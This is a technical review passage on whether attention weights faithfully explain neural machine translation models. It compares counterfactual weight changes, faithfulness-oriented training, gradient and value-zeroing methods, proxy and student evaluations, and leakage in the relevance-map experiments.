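Because the vector $u$ is the same for every text, Vashishth and colleagues compare the classifier's weight to a gate, which lets more or less of each vector through without selecting it for any particular purpose. In translation, the decoder state changes at every step, so the same source word can get a large weight for one target word and almost none for the next.

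They tested this by changing the attention weights in recurrent models. The table gives the original score for each task and how much it changed, in accuracy points for classification and BLEU points for translation. Multi30k is a set of image captions.

| Task | Original score | Equal weights in training and use | Equal weights in use only | Shuffled in use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB reviews (accuracy) | 90.7 | −0.8 | −6.3 | −5.1 |
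| English–German, Multi30k (BLEU) | 31.3 | −10.4 | −29.4 | −29.7 |
| English–German, news commentary (BLEU) | 12.6 | −8.7 | −11.8 | −12.1 |

Shuffling the attention weights left the caption translation model barely able to translate, with a BLEU score of 1.6, but the film classifier remained mostly accurate. Shuffling cross-attention in a Transformer was also very damaging. Vashishth and colleagues attribute this to cutting off the flow of information from the encoder to the decoder.

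Weights in classifiers may still be informative even if they act as a gate. A reader could learn something about a negative prediction from a gate that lets "terrible" through and blocks "the". People who looked at the three most heavily weighted words in film reviews judged them relevant to the prediction in 84 percent of cases, though the researchers did not run this evaluation on translation. When they shuffled the weights, the film classifier was still right 84 percent of the time, but a question-answering model was right only 24 percent.

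The loss of 29.7 BLEU points shows that the translation model depends on its attention, but not that each weight explains the corresponding word choice. Koehn and Knowles found a German–English model whose largest weights mostly fell one position away from the right source word. Shuffling its weights would presumably ruin its translations too, although its heat maps highlight the wrong words. The decoder depends on the right mix of annotations, but a reader can't tell from the weights in that mix which words supplied the information.

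Some of the loss also comes from giving a trained model weights unlike those it was trained with. The captions model scored 20.9 BLEU when it was trained with equal weights, but only 1.9 when the weights were made equal after training. Errors can also build up, because each wrong word joins the target prefix and affects the words after it. Measuring how much an individual word depends on its weights requires changing them only at that word's step and keeping the rest of the translation fixed.

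### Changing the weights at a single step

In *Interrogating the Explanatory Power of Attention in Neural Machine Translation*, Moradi, Kambhatla and Sarkar (2019) trained a German–English recurrent model with a type of attention introduced by Luong and colleagues and used it to translate a test set of talks. At each step, they changed the attention weights, recorded whether the model still chose the same word, and then restored the original translation before moving on. Of the 139,465 tokens in the output, 68 percent were function words such as "the" and "is", counting punctuation and the end-of-sentence token, and the rest were content words.

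In one sentence, the model translated "verfügbar" as "accessible" with most of its attention on "verfügbar". The researchers gave that word no weight at all and put the largest weight on "alle" ("everyone"), and the model still wrote "accessible". Such cases can't be dismissed as rare:

| Change to the weights at one step | Function words unchanged (%) | Content words unchanged (%) |
|---|---|---|
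| Shuffle, always moving the largest weight | 33 | 6 |
| Make all weights equal | 53 | 11 |
| Remove the largest weight | 52 | 15 |
| At least one of the three changes above | 68 | 21 |
| Keep only the largest weight | 71 | 83 |
| Keep the largest weight, spread the rest evenly | 86 | 86 |
| Use only the last encoder vector | 20 | 2 |
| Set all weights to zero | 9 | 0 |

Moradi and colleagues conclude that attention alone cannot reliably explain the model's decisions. For 68 percent of function words and 21 percent of content words, or about 53 percent of all tokens, the model produced the same token with at least one set of weights that contradicted the original. These percentages are lower bounds, since other weights might have worked where the three changes tested failed. The end-of-sentence token stayed the same 94 percent of the time, so the researchers warn against using attention to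 explain why a model stopped too early. Some content words also often stayed the same, including "bit" (88 percent) and "thing" (79 percent), whereas "just" did so only 29 percent of the time.

A defender of attention could cite the same table. For 79 percent of content words, each of the three changes altered the model's output. Removing the largest weight alone changed 85 percent of content words, while keeping only that weight preserved 83 percent. The annotation with the largest weight was therefore close to both necessary and sufficient for the model's choice of most content words. The evidence is weaker for function words, which Moradi and colleagues suggest depend more on the target prefix. If so, the heat map's main fault is omitting the prefix, which recurrent attention can't score, rather than misrepresenting the source.

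The figure for equal weights is also weaker evidence than it looks, because equal weights don't favor a different source word. In a ten-word sentence, the original word still gets a tenth of the total weight. Shuffling contradicts the original weights more clearly, and it preserved only 6 percent of content words. Combining the results of three changes also makes it more likely that at least one leaves a word unchanged.

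When all attention weights were zero, the only words that stayed the same were commas. Moradi and colleagues infer that the decoder is very good at predicting commas from the prefix. But these commas made up 9 percent of the function words, or about 8,500, and the translation contained 8,582 commas. Nearly every comma must therefore have stayed the same, which is what would happen if the model wrote a comma at every step once it received no source information. In that case, the result would be little evidence of how the model normally predicts commas.

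The end-of-sentence token was never preserved when the context vector was zero, which also complicates the researchers' suggestion that special decoder units track length and signal when to stop without relying on attention. The model needs some information from the source, but it hardly matters which annotations provide it. Using only the last encoder vector preserved 99 percent of these tokens.

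### What an unchanged word can prove

A model can choose the same word after its attention is moved because another annotation contains the same information. Moradi, Kambhatla and Sarkar (2021), in *Measuring and Improving Faithfulness of Attention in Neural Machine Translation*, describe a model that translates the Czech "za posledních sto let" ("for the last hundred years") as "for the last century". It still output "century" when they moved its attention away from "sto" ("hundred"). They call this unfaithful. However, the encoder reads "let" ("years") right after "sto", so the annotation of "let" probably contains information about "sto". If both annotations provide what the decoder needs, it could produce "century" from either one, and the original weight on "sto" may have correctly shown where the information came from.

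The prefix "for the last" may also have made "century" likely enough by itself, in which case the large weight on "sto" would have been misleading. Changing the attention weights can't distinguish between these two possibilities, but removing "sto" from the source sentence would help, because no annotation could then contain information about it. If "century" disappeared from the translation, information about "sto" was probably reaching the decoder through another annotation. If "century" remained, the prefix or the other source words were enough.

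Some evidence suggests that such redundancy is common in recurrent encoders. *The elephant in the interpretability room* (Bastings and Filippova, 2020) reports that Mohankumar and colleagues found the vectors for different words to be very similar. When they trained the encoder to make the vectors more distinct, erasing vectors changed the model's decisions more easily. This suggests that predictions stay the same when attention weights change partly because the encoder's vectors are similar, whether or not the decoder used the original weights.

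If changing the weights changes the output word, that isn't conclusive either. A decoder trained on concentrated weights may never have received a plain average of all the annotations, so its output could change because the input is unfamiliar. Serrano and Smith rescaled the remaining weights after each erasure to reduce this problem, and removing the largest weight in the 2019 translation experiment had the same effect. But even rescaled weights can produce a context vector unlike any in training.

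Counting unchanged words is a crude measure as well. If the probability of "accessible" fell from 0.95 to 0.40 and the next best word had 0.30, the output would count as unchanged. If "available" became slightly more probable than "accessible", it would count as a complete change, although the two words mean much the same here. Serrano and Smith expected this difficulty in translation, where almost anything might change the model's choice. With 50,000 candidates, an unchanged word is therefore more surprising than an unchanged yes-or-no answer, and a changed word is less informative than a changed answer. Measuring the change in probability would avoid the sharp cutoff.

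In 2020, Christopher Grimsley and colleagues objected more broadly that attention can't be a causal explanation because nobody can change it while keeping the rest of the network the same. This seems too strong for the one-step experiment. The annotations and the previous decoder state stay the same, so the result correctly shows what this decoder would do with different weights. It doesn't show what would have happened if the model had produced those weights itself, because its decoder state or annotations would then have been different.

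### Training a model to depend on its attention

The 2021 paper turns the three counterfactual changes into a measure of faithfulness:

$$F(M) = \frac{\text{number of target tokens that change under the tests}}{\text{number of target tokens}}$$

A higher score means that model $M$ changes its output more often when its weights change. For the combined score, a word has to change in all three tests. Moradi and colleagues then added a term to the training objective that rewards this behaviour:

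$$L = L_{\text{translate}} + \lambda \sum_{k} \lambda_k \log P(\hat{y}_t \mid x, \alpha'^{(k)})$$

The second term is written here for a single step. $\hat{y}_t$ is the word the model chooses with its normal weights, and $\alpha'^{(k)}$ is one of the three altered sets of weights. Minimizing $L$ lowers the probability of that word under the altered weights. Training with this term from the start worked poorly, so the researchers first trained the model normally, then added the term. They also capped the reward for each word, which removes the incentive to lower its probability much below 8 percent.

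For Czech–English, the percentage of words that changed in each test rose as follows:

| Test | Content words, before | Content words, after | Function words, before | Function words, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remove the largest weight | 83 | 91 | 46 | 83 |
| Make all weights equal | 90 | 99 | 48 | 98 |
| Shuffle | 94 | 98 | 64 | 98 |
| All three tests | 78 | 89 | 33 | 82 |

The German–English results were similar, with combined scores rising from 76 to 89 percent for content words and from 32 to 86 percent for function words. Translation quality did not fall. When the ordinary model received the same amount of extra training, BLEU was 20.4 with the new objective and 19.68 without it for Czech–English, and 25.21 against 24.85 for German–English. The researchers suggest that the objective stops the model from relying too heavily on the target prefix. For example, the ordinary model translated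 a German phrase about being hundreds of kilometres away in the north as "away from north america", while the retrained model wrote "away from north".

It's unclear how much of the higher score reflects better explanations. The model trained on the same kinds of changes that the tests use, so it could have learned to output a different word whenever it receives an unusual context vector. It would then pass the tests even if its normal weights described its choices no better than before. Training only on shuffled weights raised the function-word score on the equal-weights test from 48 to 97 percent, which is some evidence that the model learned more than this, because it had not trained on equal weights. But both changes produce unusual context vectors, so the same response could pass both tests. A stronger test would remove source words and check whether the retrained model's weights predict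 the effects better than the original model's do.

The large increase for function words also needs careful interpretation. If the prefix already determines an article, making the article depend on source attention changes how the model works, and the new heat map doesn't show how the original model chose the word. Moradi and colleagues note that researchers can leave function words out of the objective if they don't want this dependence. They also think relying on attention could help with function words that depend on distant parts of a sentence.

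Concentrating the weights did not have the same effect. A separate training term cut the normalized entropy of the Czech–English weights, a measure of how spread out they are, from 0.23 to 0.11. The combined score fell from 78 to 73 percent for content words and stayed at 33 percent for function words. The model trained for faithfulness had slightly more spread-out weights than the ordinary one. A heat map with one bright cell per row can therefore look more decisive without the model relying more on the highlighted word.

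These experiments used recurrent models with a single set of weights at each step. The researchers avoided Transformers because attention heads may differ in faithfulness. They also expect larger models to score worse, since a decoder that guesses the next word better from the prefix needs its attention less. *Learning to Deceive with Attention-Based Explanations* (Pruthi, Gupta and colleagues, 2019) showed that training can also make a model's attention misleading with little loss of accuracy.

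### Why not use a method designed for explanation?

Bastings and Filippova think researchers are debating the wrong question. They observe that most of these papers are meant to tell a model's developer which input words mattered most to a prediction. Input saliency methods, which include gradients, relevance propagation and word removal, do this by following the computation from the word embeddings to the output, while an attention weight describes only one step in the middle. Researchers also often judge attention by comparing it with gradients, so Bastings and Filippova ask why they don't simply use the gradients.

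Attention weights are convenient, but the alternatives are not much harder to get. Computing a gradient takes about one line of code in standard software and one backward pass through the network. Some of the known problems with gradients also have remedies. Integrated gradients, for instance, deals with saturation by averaging the gradient over several points between a neutral baseline $b$, such as an embedding of all zeros, and the actual embedding $w$:

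$$\phi(w) = (w - b)^{\top}\, \frac{1}{m} \sum_{k=1}^{m} \frac{\partial P}{\partial w}\bigg|_{\,b + \frac{k}{m}(w - b)}$$

Suppose an output equals its single input until the input reaches 1, then stays at 1. At an input of 2, the gradient is zero, which suggests that the input doesn't matter. Between 0 and 2, the gradient is 1 over the first half of the range and 0 over the second, so its average is 0.5. Multiplying that average by the input of 2 gives 1, which is how much the input raised the output.

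Bastings and Filippova acknowledge that saliency methods have limits. Removing a word can change a prediction because the damaged sentence is unlike the training data, even if the word was unimportant. Some methods give unreliable results, and no list of separate word scores can fully explain a nonlinear model. They also think it is worth studying what attention does inside a model. Attention may also suit other users, such as people who finish a task faster when words are highlighted.

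*Is Attention Explanation?*, a survey by Bibal, Cardon and colleagues (2022), offers two replies. The first is that attention is already part of the model, so it would be useful if it could also explain predictions without an extra tool. The second is that the debate has led researchers to develop ways of making attention more faithful, including the training objective from 2021. Neither reply shows that ordinary attention ranks words better than a saliency method does, because the first is mainly about convenience and the second concerns models that people would have to retrain.

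A more serious difficulty is that saliency methods are not a reliable standard for judging attention. *Order in the Court* (2021) compared several explanation methods, including attention, on classification tasks and found only slight agreement between them. According to Bibal and colleagues, it concluded that agreement between methods should not be used to judge explanations. This weakens Jain and Wallace's correlation argument, which even Wiegreffe and Pinter had accepted. The low correlations still show that attention and gradients can't both correctly rank the same thing, but they don't show which one is wrong.

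Bibal and colleagues conclude that it is still unclear how to evaluate faithfulness, and that papers are hard to compare because they use different tasks, models and definitions. They find the case for attention stronger in some tasks than in others. Of the works in their literature overview, only the comparison by Vashishth and colleagues and the 2021 paper by Moradi and colleagues include translation among their tasks. Much of the general debate is therefore based on models that need attention less than translation models do.

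### Positions in 2025 and 2026

Researchers still disagree, though recent work tends to combine attention with another check. *Explainable Statute Prediction via Attention-based Model and LLM Prompting* (2025), which predicts which laws apply to a legal case, sides with Wiegreffe and Pinter. It treats attention as a partial explanation and tests it by removing the sentences with the highest weights to see whether the prediction changes. *Integrating attention into explanation frameworks for language and vision transformers* (2025) proposes building attention into established explanation methods. It describes earlier work that multiplies each weight by its gradient, so a large weight counts for little if changing it would barely affect the output.

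*In Transformer We Trust?* (2026) describes raw attention as unreliable as a causal explanation, but notes that people still use it widely to debug models. These positions are compatible because a developer who sees a translation model attending to the wrong noun has a useful hint, which they can then test by removing the noun. According to *Attention mechanisms in neural networks* (2026), researchers are still studying how attention as a mechanism relates to attention as an explanation.

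Dangal and Shakya (2026), in *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention*, tested the causal role of attention in small general-purpose language models. They raised the energies of articles, prepositions and punctuation marks in every head and layer, which increased the average attention to these tokens by 16 to 24 percent in the models they checked. The change had no measurable effect on the performance of GPT-2 or a 1-billion-parameter LLaMA model, seemed to harm a 3-billion-parameter one, and had mixed effects on a fourth model, which roughly cancelled out. They conclude that average attention is "largely descriptive rather than prescriptive".

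The experiment is only indirect evidence about translation. Dangal and Shakya confirmed the increase in attention for tokens five positions back, but the null results are for distances of 40 to 90 tokens. They ran each LLaMA model with only two random seeds. Pushing every head in the same direction could also hide the effect of a few important ones, such as the head that improved pronoun translation when Maka and colleagues changed it alone.

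## How attention compares with gradients and word removal

Attention weights, gradients and word removal often rank words differently, and comparing the rankings can't show which is right. Some researchers have instead tested whether the scores are useful by rebuilding a model's prediction from the highest-scoring words, removing those words from the sentence, or giving the scores to a second model that is learning to translate. Attention does worse than some of the alternatives in the first two tests but often does best in the third, probably because the third measures something different.

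### Predicting the model's choice from a few words

Li and colleagues based their 2020 comparison on the idea that if a method finds the words that matter to a prediction, those words alone should be enough to predict the model's output. At each decoding step, they select the $k$ highest-scoring source words and the $k$ highest-scoring words in the target prefix. They then train a new network, the proxy, to predict the original model's top prediction from these words alone.

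Suppose $k = 1$ and a model translating "history is a great teacher." has written "die" and now ranks "Geschichte" first. The proxy has a good chance of learning the connection to "Geschichte" if a method selects "history" and "die", but not if it selects "teacher" and "die".

The researchers test the proxy on sentences it wasn't trained on and measure its perplexity:

$$\mathrm{PPL} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{N} \sum \log Q(\hat{y}_t \mid \mathcal{W}^k_\phi(C_t))\right)$$

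Here $\mathcal{W}^k_\phi(C_t)$ is the set of words selected by the relevance score $\phi$, $\hat{y}_t$ is the original model's first choice, $Q$ is the probability the proxy gives it, and the sum covers all $N$ predictions. Lower perplexity is better. If the proxy gives the original model's first choices probabilities of 0.5 and 0.125 at two steps, the perplexity is 4, the same as if it had been choosing among four equally likely words each time.

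A simpler test would keep the original model and replace the unselected words with zero embeddings. Li and colleagues tried this and got very poor predictions. On German–English, the perplexity was 54.3 with the words selected by prediction difference and 13,400 with those selected by the weighted gradient. The vocabulary has only 8,876 entries, so guessing evenly among them would have beaten the second result. The model had learned to translate from full contexts, so its failure on two isolated words is weak evidence about whether they were the right two. A proxy trained on such pairs doesn't have this problem.

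The table gives the proxy's perplexity for Transformers with $k = 1$. The IWSLT datasets are fairly small collections of translated talks, and the WMT datasets are much larger.

| Task | Prediction difference | Gradient norm | Attention | Weighted gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IWSLT German–English | 5.5 | 10.8 | 13.9 | 119.5 |
| IWSLT Chinese–English | 10.8 | 19.0 | 30.8 | 180.9 |
| IWSLT French–English | 4.6 | 8.7 | 12.1 | 155.4 |
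| WMT German–English | 5.4 | 15.1 | 17.0 | 197.4 |
| WMT Chinese–English | 7.7 | 16.5 | 27.3 | 263.5 |
| WMT French–English | 4.1 | 11.8 | 41.1 | 163.7 |

The methods rank in the same order on all six tasks. In the first row, a perplexity of 5.5 means that the proxy gave the model's choice a typical probability of about 18 percent, compared with 7 percent for attention. The order also stayed the same when the model continued its own translations instead of human ones, and with more words per side, although the three better methods gained little beyond $k = 2$.

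The very poor result for the weighted gradient probably doesn't apply to every version of the method. Ding and colleagues got good alignments from a Transformer only by averaging the weighted gradient over noisy copies of the sentence, and Li and colleagues don't mention doing this.

The order of attention and the gradient norm is less certain than the ranks of the other methods. On WMT Chinese–English, attention has a better alignment error rate than the gradient norm (42.1 against 49.3) but worse perplexity. Li and colleagues consider these results compatible because alignment error reflects human judgement, while perplexity reflects the model's behaviour. However, attention also did better when they masked the original model's input, both on this task and on WMT German–English. They reasonably distrust the masking results, but the gradient norm's lead depends on training a proxy, whereas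 prediction difference came first and the weighted gradient last under all three measures.

### What a proxy can learn

The conclusion about attention applies only to Transformers, because recurrent attention can't select a prefix word. For the recurrent German–English model, perplexity was 6.5 with prediction difference and 8.1 with the gradient norm. Giving the proxy only source words would have allowed a comparison with recurrent attention, but the paper doesn't report one.

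The Transformer result also depends on how the researchers combined heads and layers, which they don't specify. With $k = 1$, each method can select only one source word. If the largest attention weight falls on the end-of-sentence token, the proxy receives almost no information about the source, even if the second-largest weight is on the right word.

A proxy can also succeed through patterns that the original model didn't use. Suppose a model produced "York" because of the Chinese word "niuyue" and didn't use "New" in the prefix. A method that selected "New" would be wrong about the model, but the proxy could still predict "York" from "New". Low perplexity therefore shows that the selected words are enough to predict the model's output, but not that the model used them.

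Unlike attention weights, prediction difference and gradients depend on the word the model chose, which gives them another advantage. For the first word of a German translation of "Yesterday she left", prediction difference would probably select "Yesterday" if the model chose "gestern" and "she" if it chose "sie". The proxy could then predict the model's choice from the selection alone. This makes the proxy's task easier, but it isn't a flaw in prediction difference, because an explanation should depend on the word it explains.

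Regular selections are also easier to learn. Li and colleagues counted the distinct combinations of selected words and predicted word on IWSLT German–English. Prediction difference produced 1.62 million, the gradient norm 1.89 million, attention 1.97 million and the weighted gradient 2.62 million. Ranking the methods by perplexity gives the same order. They suggest that prediction difference does well partly because its patterns recur more often. The experiment doesn't distinguish between patterns that recur because the model works that way and patterns that recur because the method tends to pick the same obvious words. It also has no control in which the proxy receives randomly selected words.

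### Removing the highest-scoring words

He, Tu and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Understanding Neural Machine Translation with Word Importance*, tested the prediction that if a method ranks source words correctly, removing the top ones should damage the translation most. Their preferred method was integrated gradients, with zero embeddings as the baseline. They summed each source word's scores over all the target words to get its importance to the whole translation. For attention, they used the word's largest weight instead, because this worked better than the sum.

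They removed up to five words per sentence in three ways: deleting them, replacing their embeddings with zeros, or substituting other words with the same part of speech. On Chinese–English, removing the words chosen by integrated gradients lowered BLEU by about 1 point more than removing those chosen by attention. With five words removed, it lowered BLEU by over 4 points more than removing random words. Integrated gradients might have an advantage when embeddings are replaced with zeros, because it uses a zero baseline, but it also came first with the other two methods.

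The result held for Transformers translating English to or from French, Japanese or Chinese. It also held for RNN-search, where the comparison is possible because it involves only source words. This extends the case against attention to recurrent models, which the proxy experiment couldn't cover.

However, the Transformer's attention weights came from its last layer, which is often not the best one. A different layer might have narrowed the gap, which was only 1 point. A word's importance to a sentence also differs from its relevance to one target word. In the Chinese–English data, source words that correspond to two or more target words made up 8.7 percent of all words but received 14.6 percent of the importance. Removing such a word affects several target words at once, so the effect doesn't show that a method can explain any one of them.

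Removing words one at a time is not always a reliable way to measure their relevance. He et al. also ranked words by how much BLEU fell when each was masked separately. As expected, this ranking was the best at choosing a single word to mask, but integrated gradients did better with two or more, probably because single removals miss redundancy between words. Prediction difference has the same weakness.

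He and colleagues also used the scores to detect source words that translation models sometimes leave out, which should have low importance. Human annotators marked 553 such words in 500 Chinese–English translations. Flagging the 15 percent of words with the lowest importance gave an F1 score of 0.342 for integrated gradients, 0.192 for single-word masking and 0.119 for attention. None of these methods is accurate enough to rely on, but the difference between them is much clearer than the 1-point difference in BLEU.

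### Value zeroing

Removing a source word takes away the information it supplies, but it also changes other words' vectors and the queries, keys and attention weights computed from them. *Quantifying Context Mixing in Transformers* (Mohebbi, Zuidema and colleagues, 2023) proposed a narrower intervention called value zeroing, which sets one position's value vectors to zero in every head of a layer. The queries and keys are left alone, so the attention weights in that layer stay the same, but the chosen position contributes nothing to the layer's attention output.

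The score is the change in the layer's output, measured by cosine distance:

$$C_{i,j} = 1 - \cos(\tilde{x}_i^{\neg j}, \tilde{x}_i)$$

Here $\tilde{x}_i$ is the normal output vector at position $i$, and $\tilde{x}_i^{\neg j}$ is the output when position $j$ contributes nothing. If the vector changes from (3, 4) to (4, 3), the cosine is 0.96 and the score is 0.04.

Setting value vectors to zero solves the problem of large weights on short vectors, because zeroing a vector that is already near zero changes almost nothing. The score also accounts for the feed-forward network, which norm-based measures and ALTI+ leave out. But it describes one layer at a time, so above the first layer, like attention weights, it scores vectors that already mix information from several words.

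Mohebbi and colleagues tested the method on encoders such as BERT, not on translation models. They used sentences in which one word determines the answer, such as "pictures" in "The pictures of Martha do not disgust Anne", where the model has to choose between "do" and "does". Raw attention weights were worse than random scores at identifying the deciding word.

They also replaced each word with a blank and measured how much the probability of the right answer fell. They then combined each method's scores across layers with attention rollout. The rank correlation with the measured effects was 0.26 for value zeroing, 0.19 for the norm-based measure and −0.10 for raw attention. Value zeroing did best, but a correlation of 0.26 is too low for it to replace removing the word.

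### Giving relevance maps to a student

A third kind of test gives the scores to another model. In *Quantifying the Overlap*, Nourbakhsh, Lamsiyah and Schommer (2025) computed a relevance map for each sentence pair, a table of scores linking every source word to every target word. They kept only the highest score in each row, which turned the map into a set of hard links. They trained new translation models, multiplying the energies in the encoder's self-attention by these links. On French–English, BLEU rose from 28.79 to 40.00 with maps from attention, to 39.95 with maps from value zeroing, and to 30.02 with maps from the gradient norm.

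In March 2026, Nourbakhsh and colleagues repeated the test with the full range of scores and eight explanation methods. The maps came from two trained translation models that served as teachers, Marian-MT (about 74 million parameters) and mBART (610 million). The student had the same architecture as Marian-MT and learned from scratch on 220,000 sentence pairs per language pair. The researchers reasoned that a map should help the student translate if it captures how source and target are connected.

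They rescaled each map to run from 0 to 1 and tried four ways of combining a map score $m$ with an energy $a$ before the softmax: adding them ($a + m$), multiplying them ($a \times m$), averaging them, or replacing $a$ with $m$. Multiplying worked best with nearly every method. The table gives German–English BLEU scores for multiplication:

| Map given to the student | From Marian-MT | From mBART |
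|---|---|---|
| None | 25.8 | 26.1 |
| Attention | 45.8 | 39.0 |
| Value zeroing | 45.8 | 51.4 |
| Layer gradient × activation | 37.7 | 32.2 |
| Integrated gradients | 35.4 | 28.8 |
| Gradient norm | 33.8 | 28.4 |
| GradientSHAP | 29.1 | 24.9 |

Layer gradient × activation multiplies the encoder's final vectors by their gradients. GradientSHAP averages gradients over randomly chosen starting points. The other two methods, DeepLIFT and input × gradient, scored about the same as the gradient norm.

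With Marian-MT maps, attention raised BLEU by 20.0 points on German–English and by as much as 28.8 on French–English. With mBART maps, it did worse than value zeroing on all three language pairs. On German–English, it lowered BLEU by 1.1 to 1.9 points with the three other ways of combining scores. Nourbakhsh and colleagues attribute this to mBART's attention, which puts high values on the last source token for every target word.

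Multiplication may work better because the student can learn large energies, which amplify small differences between scores. After rescaling, the last token scores 1 and the other words might score 0.02 and 0.05. Adding such small numbers to the energies hardly changes the weights. Replacement is also limited, because energies between 0 and 1 give the top word at most 2.7 times the weight of the bottom one, however clear the map is.

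Multiplication doesn't block low-scoring words, though. A map score of 0 sets a word's energy to 0, which raises it if it was negative. If two words have energies of 2 and −3 and map scores of 1 and 0, the second word's weight rises from under 1 percent to 12 percent. The student presumably learns to allow for this during training.

### How the maps give away the translation

Gains of 20 BLEU points are far larger than a better explanation alone could plausibly produce. The researchers compute each map from the source sentence and its finished translation, then give it to the student in both training and testing. The student therefore has information about the translation it is supposed to produce before it generates the first word. The map can show how long the translation is, in what order it translates the source words, and which source words correspond to several target words.

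In one of the paper's examples, the German sentence "Ich dachte, dass es damit beendet wäre" has the human translation "I thought that would be the end of it." Without a map, the student translated it as "I thought it was finished", a good translation that scores only 9.9 BLEU. With a value-zeroing map from Marian-MT, it produced "I thought this might be the end of it", which scores 58.1. Nothing in the German favours the longer wording, so the student probably got it from the map.

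Nourbakhsh and colleagues acknowledge this, calling the set-up an oracle setting and treating the BLEU scores as relative indicators of explanation quality, not as ordinary test results. But the leak can also affect the ranking, because a map that reveals more of the translation will score higher whether or not it describes the teacher accurately.

In two controls, random maps lowered German–English BLEU to 23.0 and nearly diagonal maps lowered it to 21.6, so the student doesn't benefit from just any map. But neither kind of map contains information about the particular translation, so the controls don't test whether that information leaks.

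The 2025 experiments come closer to such a test. Nourbakhsh and colleagues also gave students maps marking every pair of source and target words that shared a part of speech. These maps describe only the sentence pair, not how any translation model works. They raised BLEU to 43.46 for French–English and 40.57 for Spanish–Italian, higher than any of the explanation methods did, but they did worse than attention and value zeroing on the other two language pairs. Being able to mark several links per word may have helped the part-of-speech maps, but the result shows that a map can be very useful to a student without explaining a model.

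The location of the gains also points to the leak. The maps rarely helped and often hurt in cross-attention, even though cross-attention, like the maps, links source words to target words. Replacing the student's cross-attention with Marian-MT's attention maps cut German–English BLEU from 25.8 to 15.7. Nourbakhsh and colleagues suspect that the student's translation diverges from the one used to produce the map, so the map's later rows apply to the wrong words. In the encoder, by contrast, the student has the whole map before it starts generating the translation.

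In a further experiment, students had to reproduce the teacher's translations instead of human ones. This is closer to a test of faithfulness, since the target is the teacher's output. On German–English, attention maps raised BLEU from 54.6 to 75.4, value zeroing to 74.2 and the gradient norm to 66.6. But the researchers computed these maps from the teacher's finished translation and again gave them to the student at test time, so the maps still leak information about the target.

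Pruthi, Bansal and colleagues (2020) had avoided this problem in *Evaluating Explanations* by giving students explanations only during training. They point out that an explanation available at test time can encode the answer, for example by highlighting the first word whenever the teacher's output is 0 and the second whenever it is 1. In their text classification experiments, attention and integrated gradients helped students most, while plain gradients were among the least helpful. Attention's advantage over plain gradients therefore doesn't always depend on explanations revealing the answer, but Nourbakhsh and colleagues have no equivalent test for translation.

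### Maps that are easy to reproduce

Nourbakhsh and colleagues suspected that students benefit most from maps that a Transformer could have produced itself. To test this, they trained a small Transformer, the Attributor, to reconstruct each method's maps from the source sentence and its translation. They measured how many of the three highest-scoring source words for each target word the Attributor got right. Across the eight methods, this overlap correlated with the student's BLEU score at between 0.88 and 0.97. The match between the full distributions of scores predicted BLEU much less well.

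They present this as an explanation for the ranking, and it is convincing, but it also counts against reading the ranking as a measure of faithfulness. The Attributor receives only the two sentences when it reconstructs a map, not the teacher's internal computations. A map it reconstructs well is therefore largely predictable from the sentence pair, as a word alignment would be. If a teacher translated one sentence in an unusual way, a faithful map would have to show it, and that map would be harder for the Attributor to predict.

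### Why the rankings differ

Attention and the gradient norm are the only two types of score tested in both the 2020 and 2026 studies, and the studies rank them in opposite orders. On German–English, the 2020 study's proxy did better with the gradient norm, with a perplexity of 10.8 compared with 13.9 for attention (lower is better). The 2026 study's student did better with attention, with a BLEU score of 45.8 compared with 33.8 for the gradient norm. Prediction difference, which performed clearly best in 2020, wasn't tested in the later study, which left out most removal-based methods because of the computation they require.

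The proxy has to predict a word from the few context words it receives, so a method does well if it selects words that carry enough information. The student already has the whole source sentence, so it gains most from learning how the translation is arranged. Attention maps may show this well even when they omit words that influenced the choice. For the ambiguous noun "Stelle", a student can use a link between "Stelle" and "job". A score showing that "people" elsewhere in the sentence ruled out "location" helps it less, because "people" is already in its input.

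This may also explain why the same three methods usually led the 2026 ranking. Attention, value zeroing and layer gradient × activation all score vectors inside the network, which already combine each word with its context. The other five trace the prediction back to the original word embeddings, so they may spread relevance across the words that supplied the context. That should make their maps less like word alignments, but it is closer to what a relevance score is supposed to measure.

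The treatment of the prefix also differs. Half of the words the proxy receives come from the prefix, so attention's poor result in 2020 could be partly due to decoder self-attention selecting unhelpful target words. The student's maps cover only source words, so they can't be used to check whether attention scores the prefix correctly.

Some of the disagreement over gradients may come from how researchers turn a vector into one number. Integrated gradients gives each entry of a word's embedding a positive or negative contribution, and the sum of these contributions is the word's net effect. Nourbakhsh and colleagues instead used the length of the vector of contributions. With contributions of 0.3 and −0.3, the net effect is 0 but the length is 0.42, so a word whose effects cancel out would look important. The poor results for integrated gradients in 2026 therefore don't directly contradict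 He and colleagues' finding that it outperformed attention in word-removal tests.
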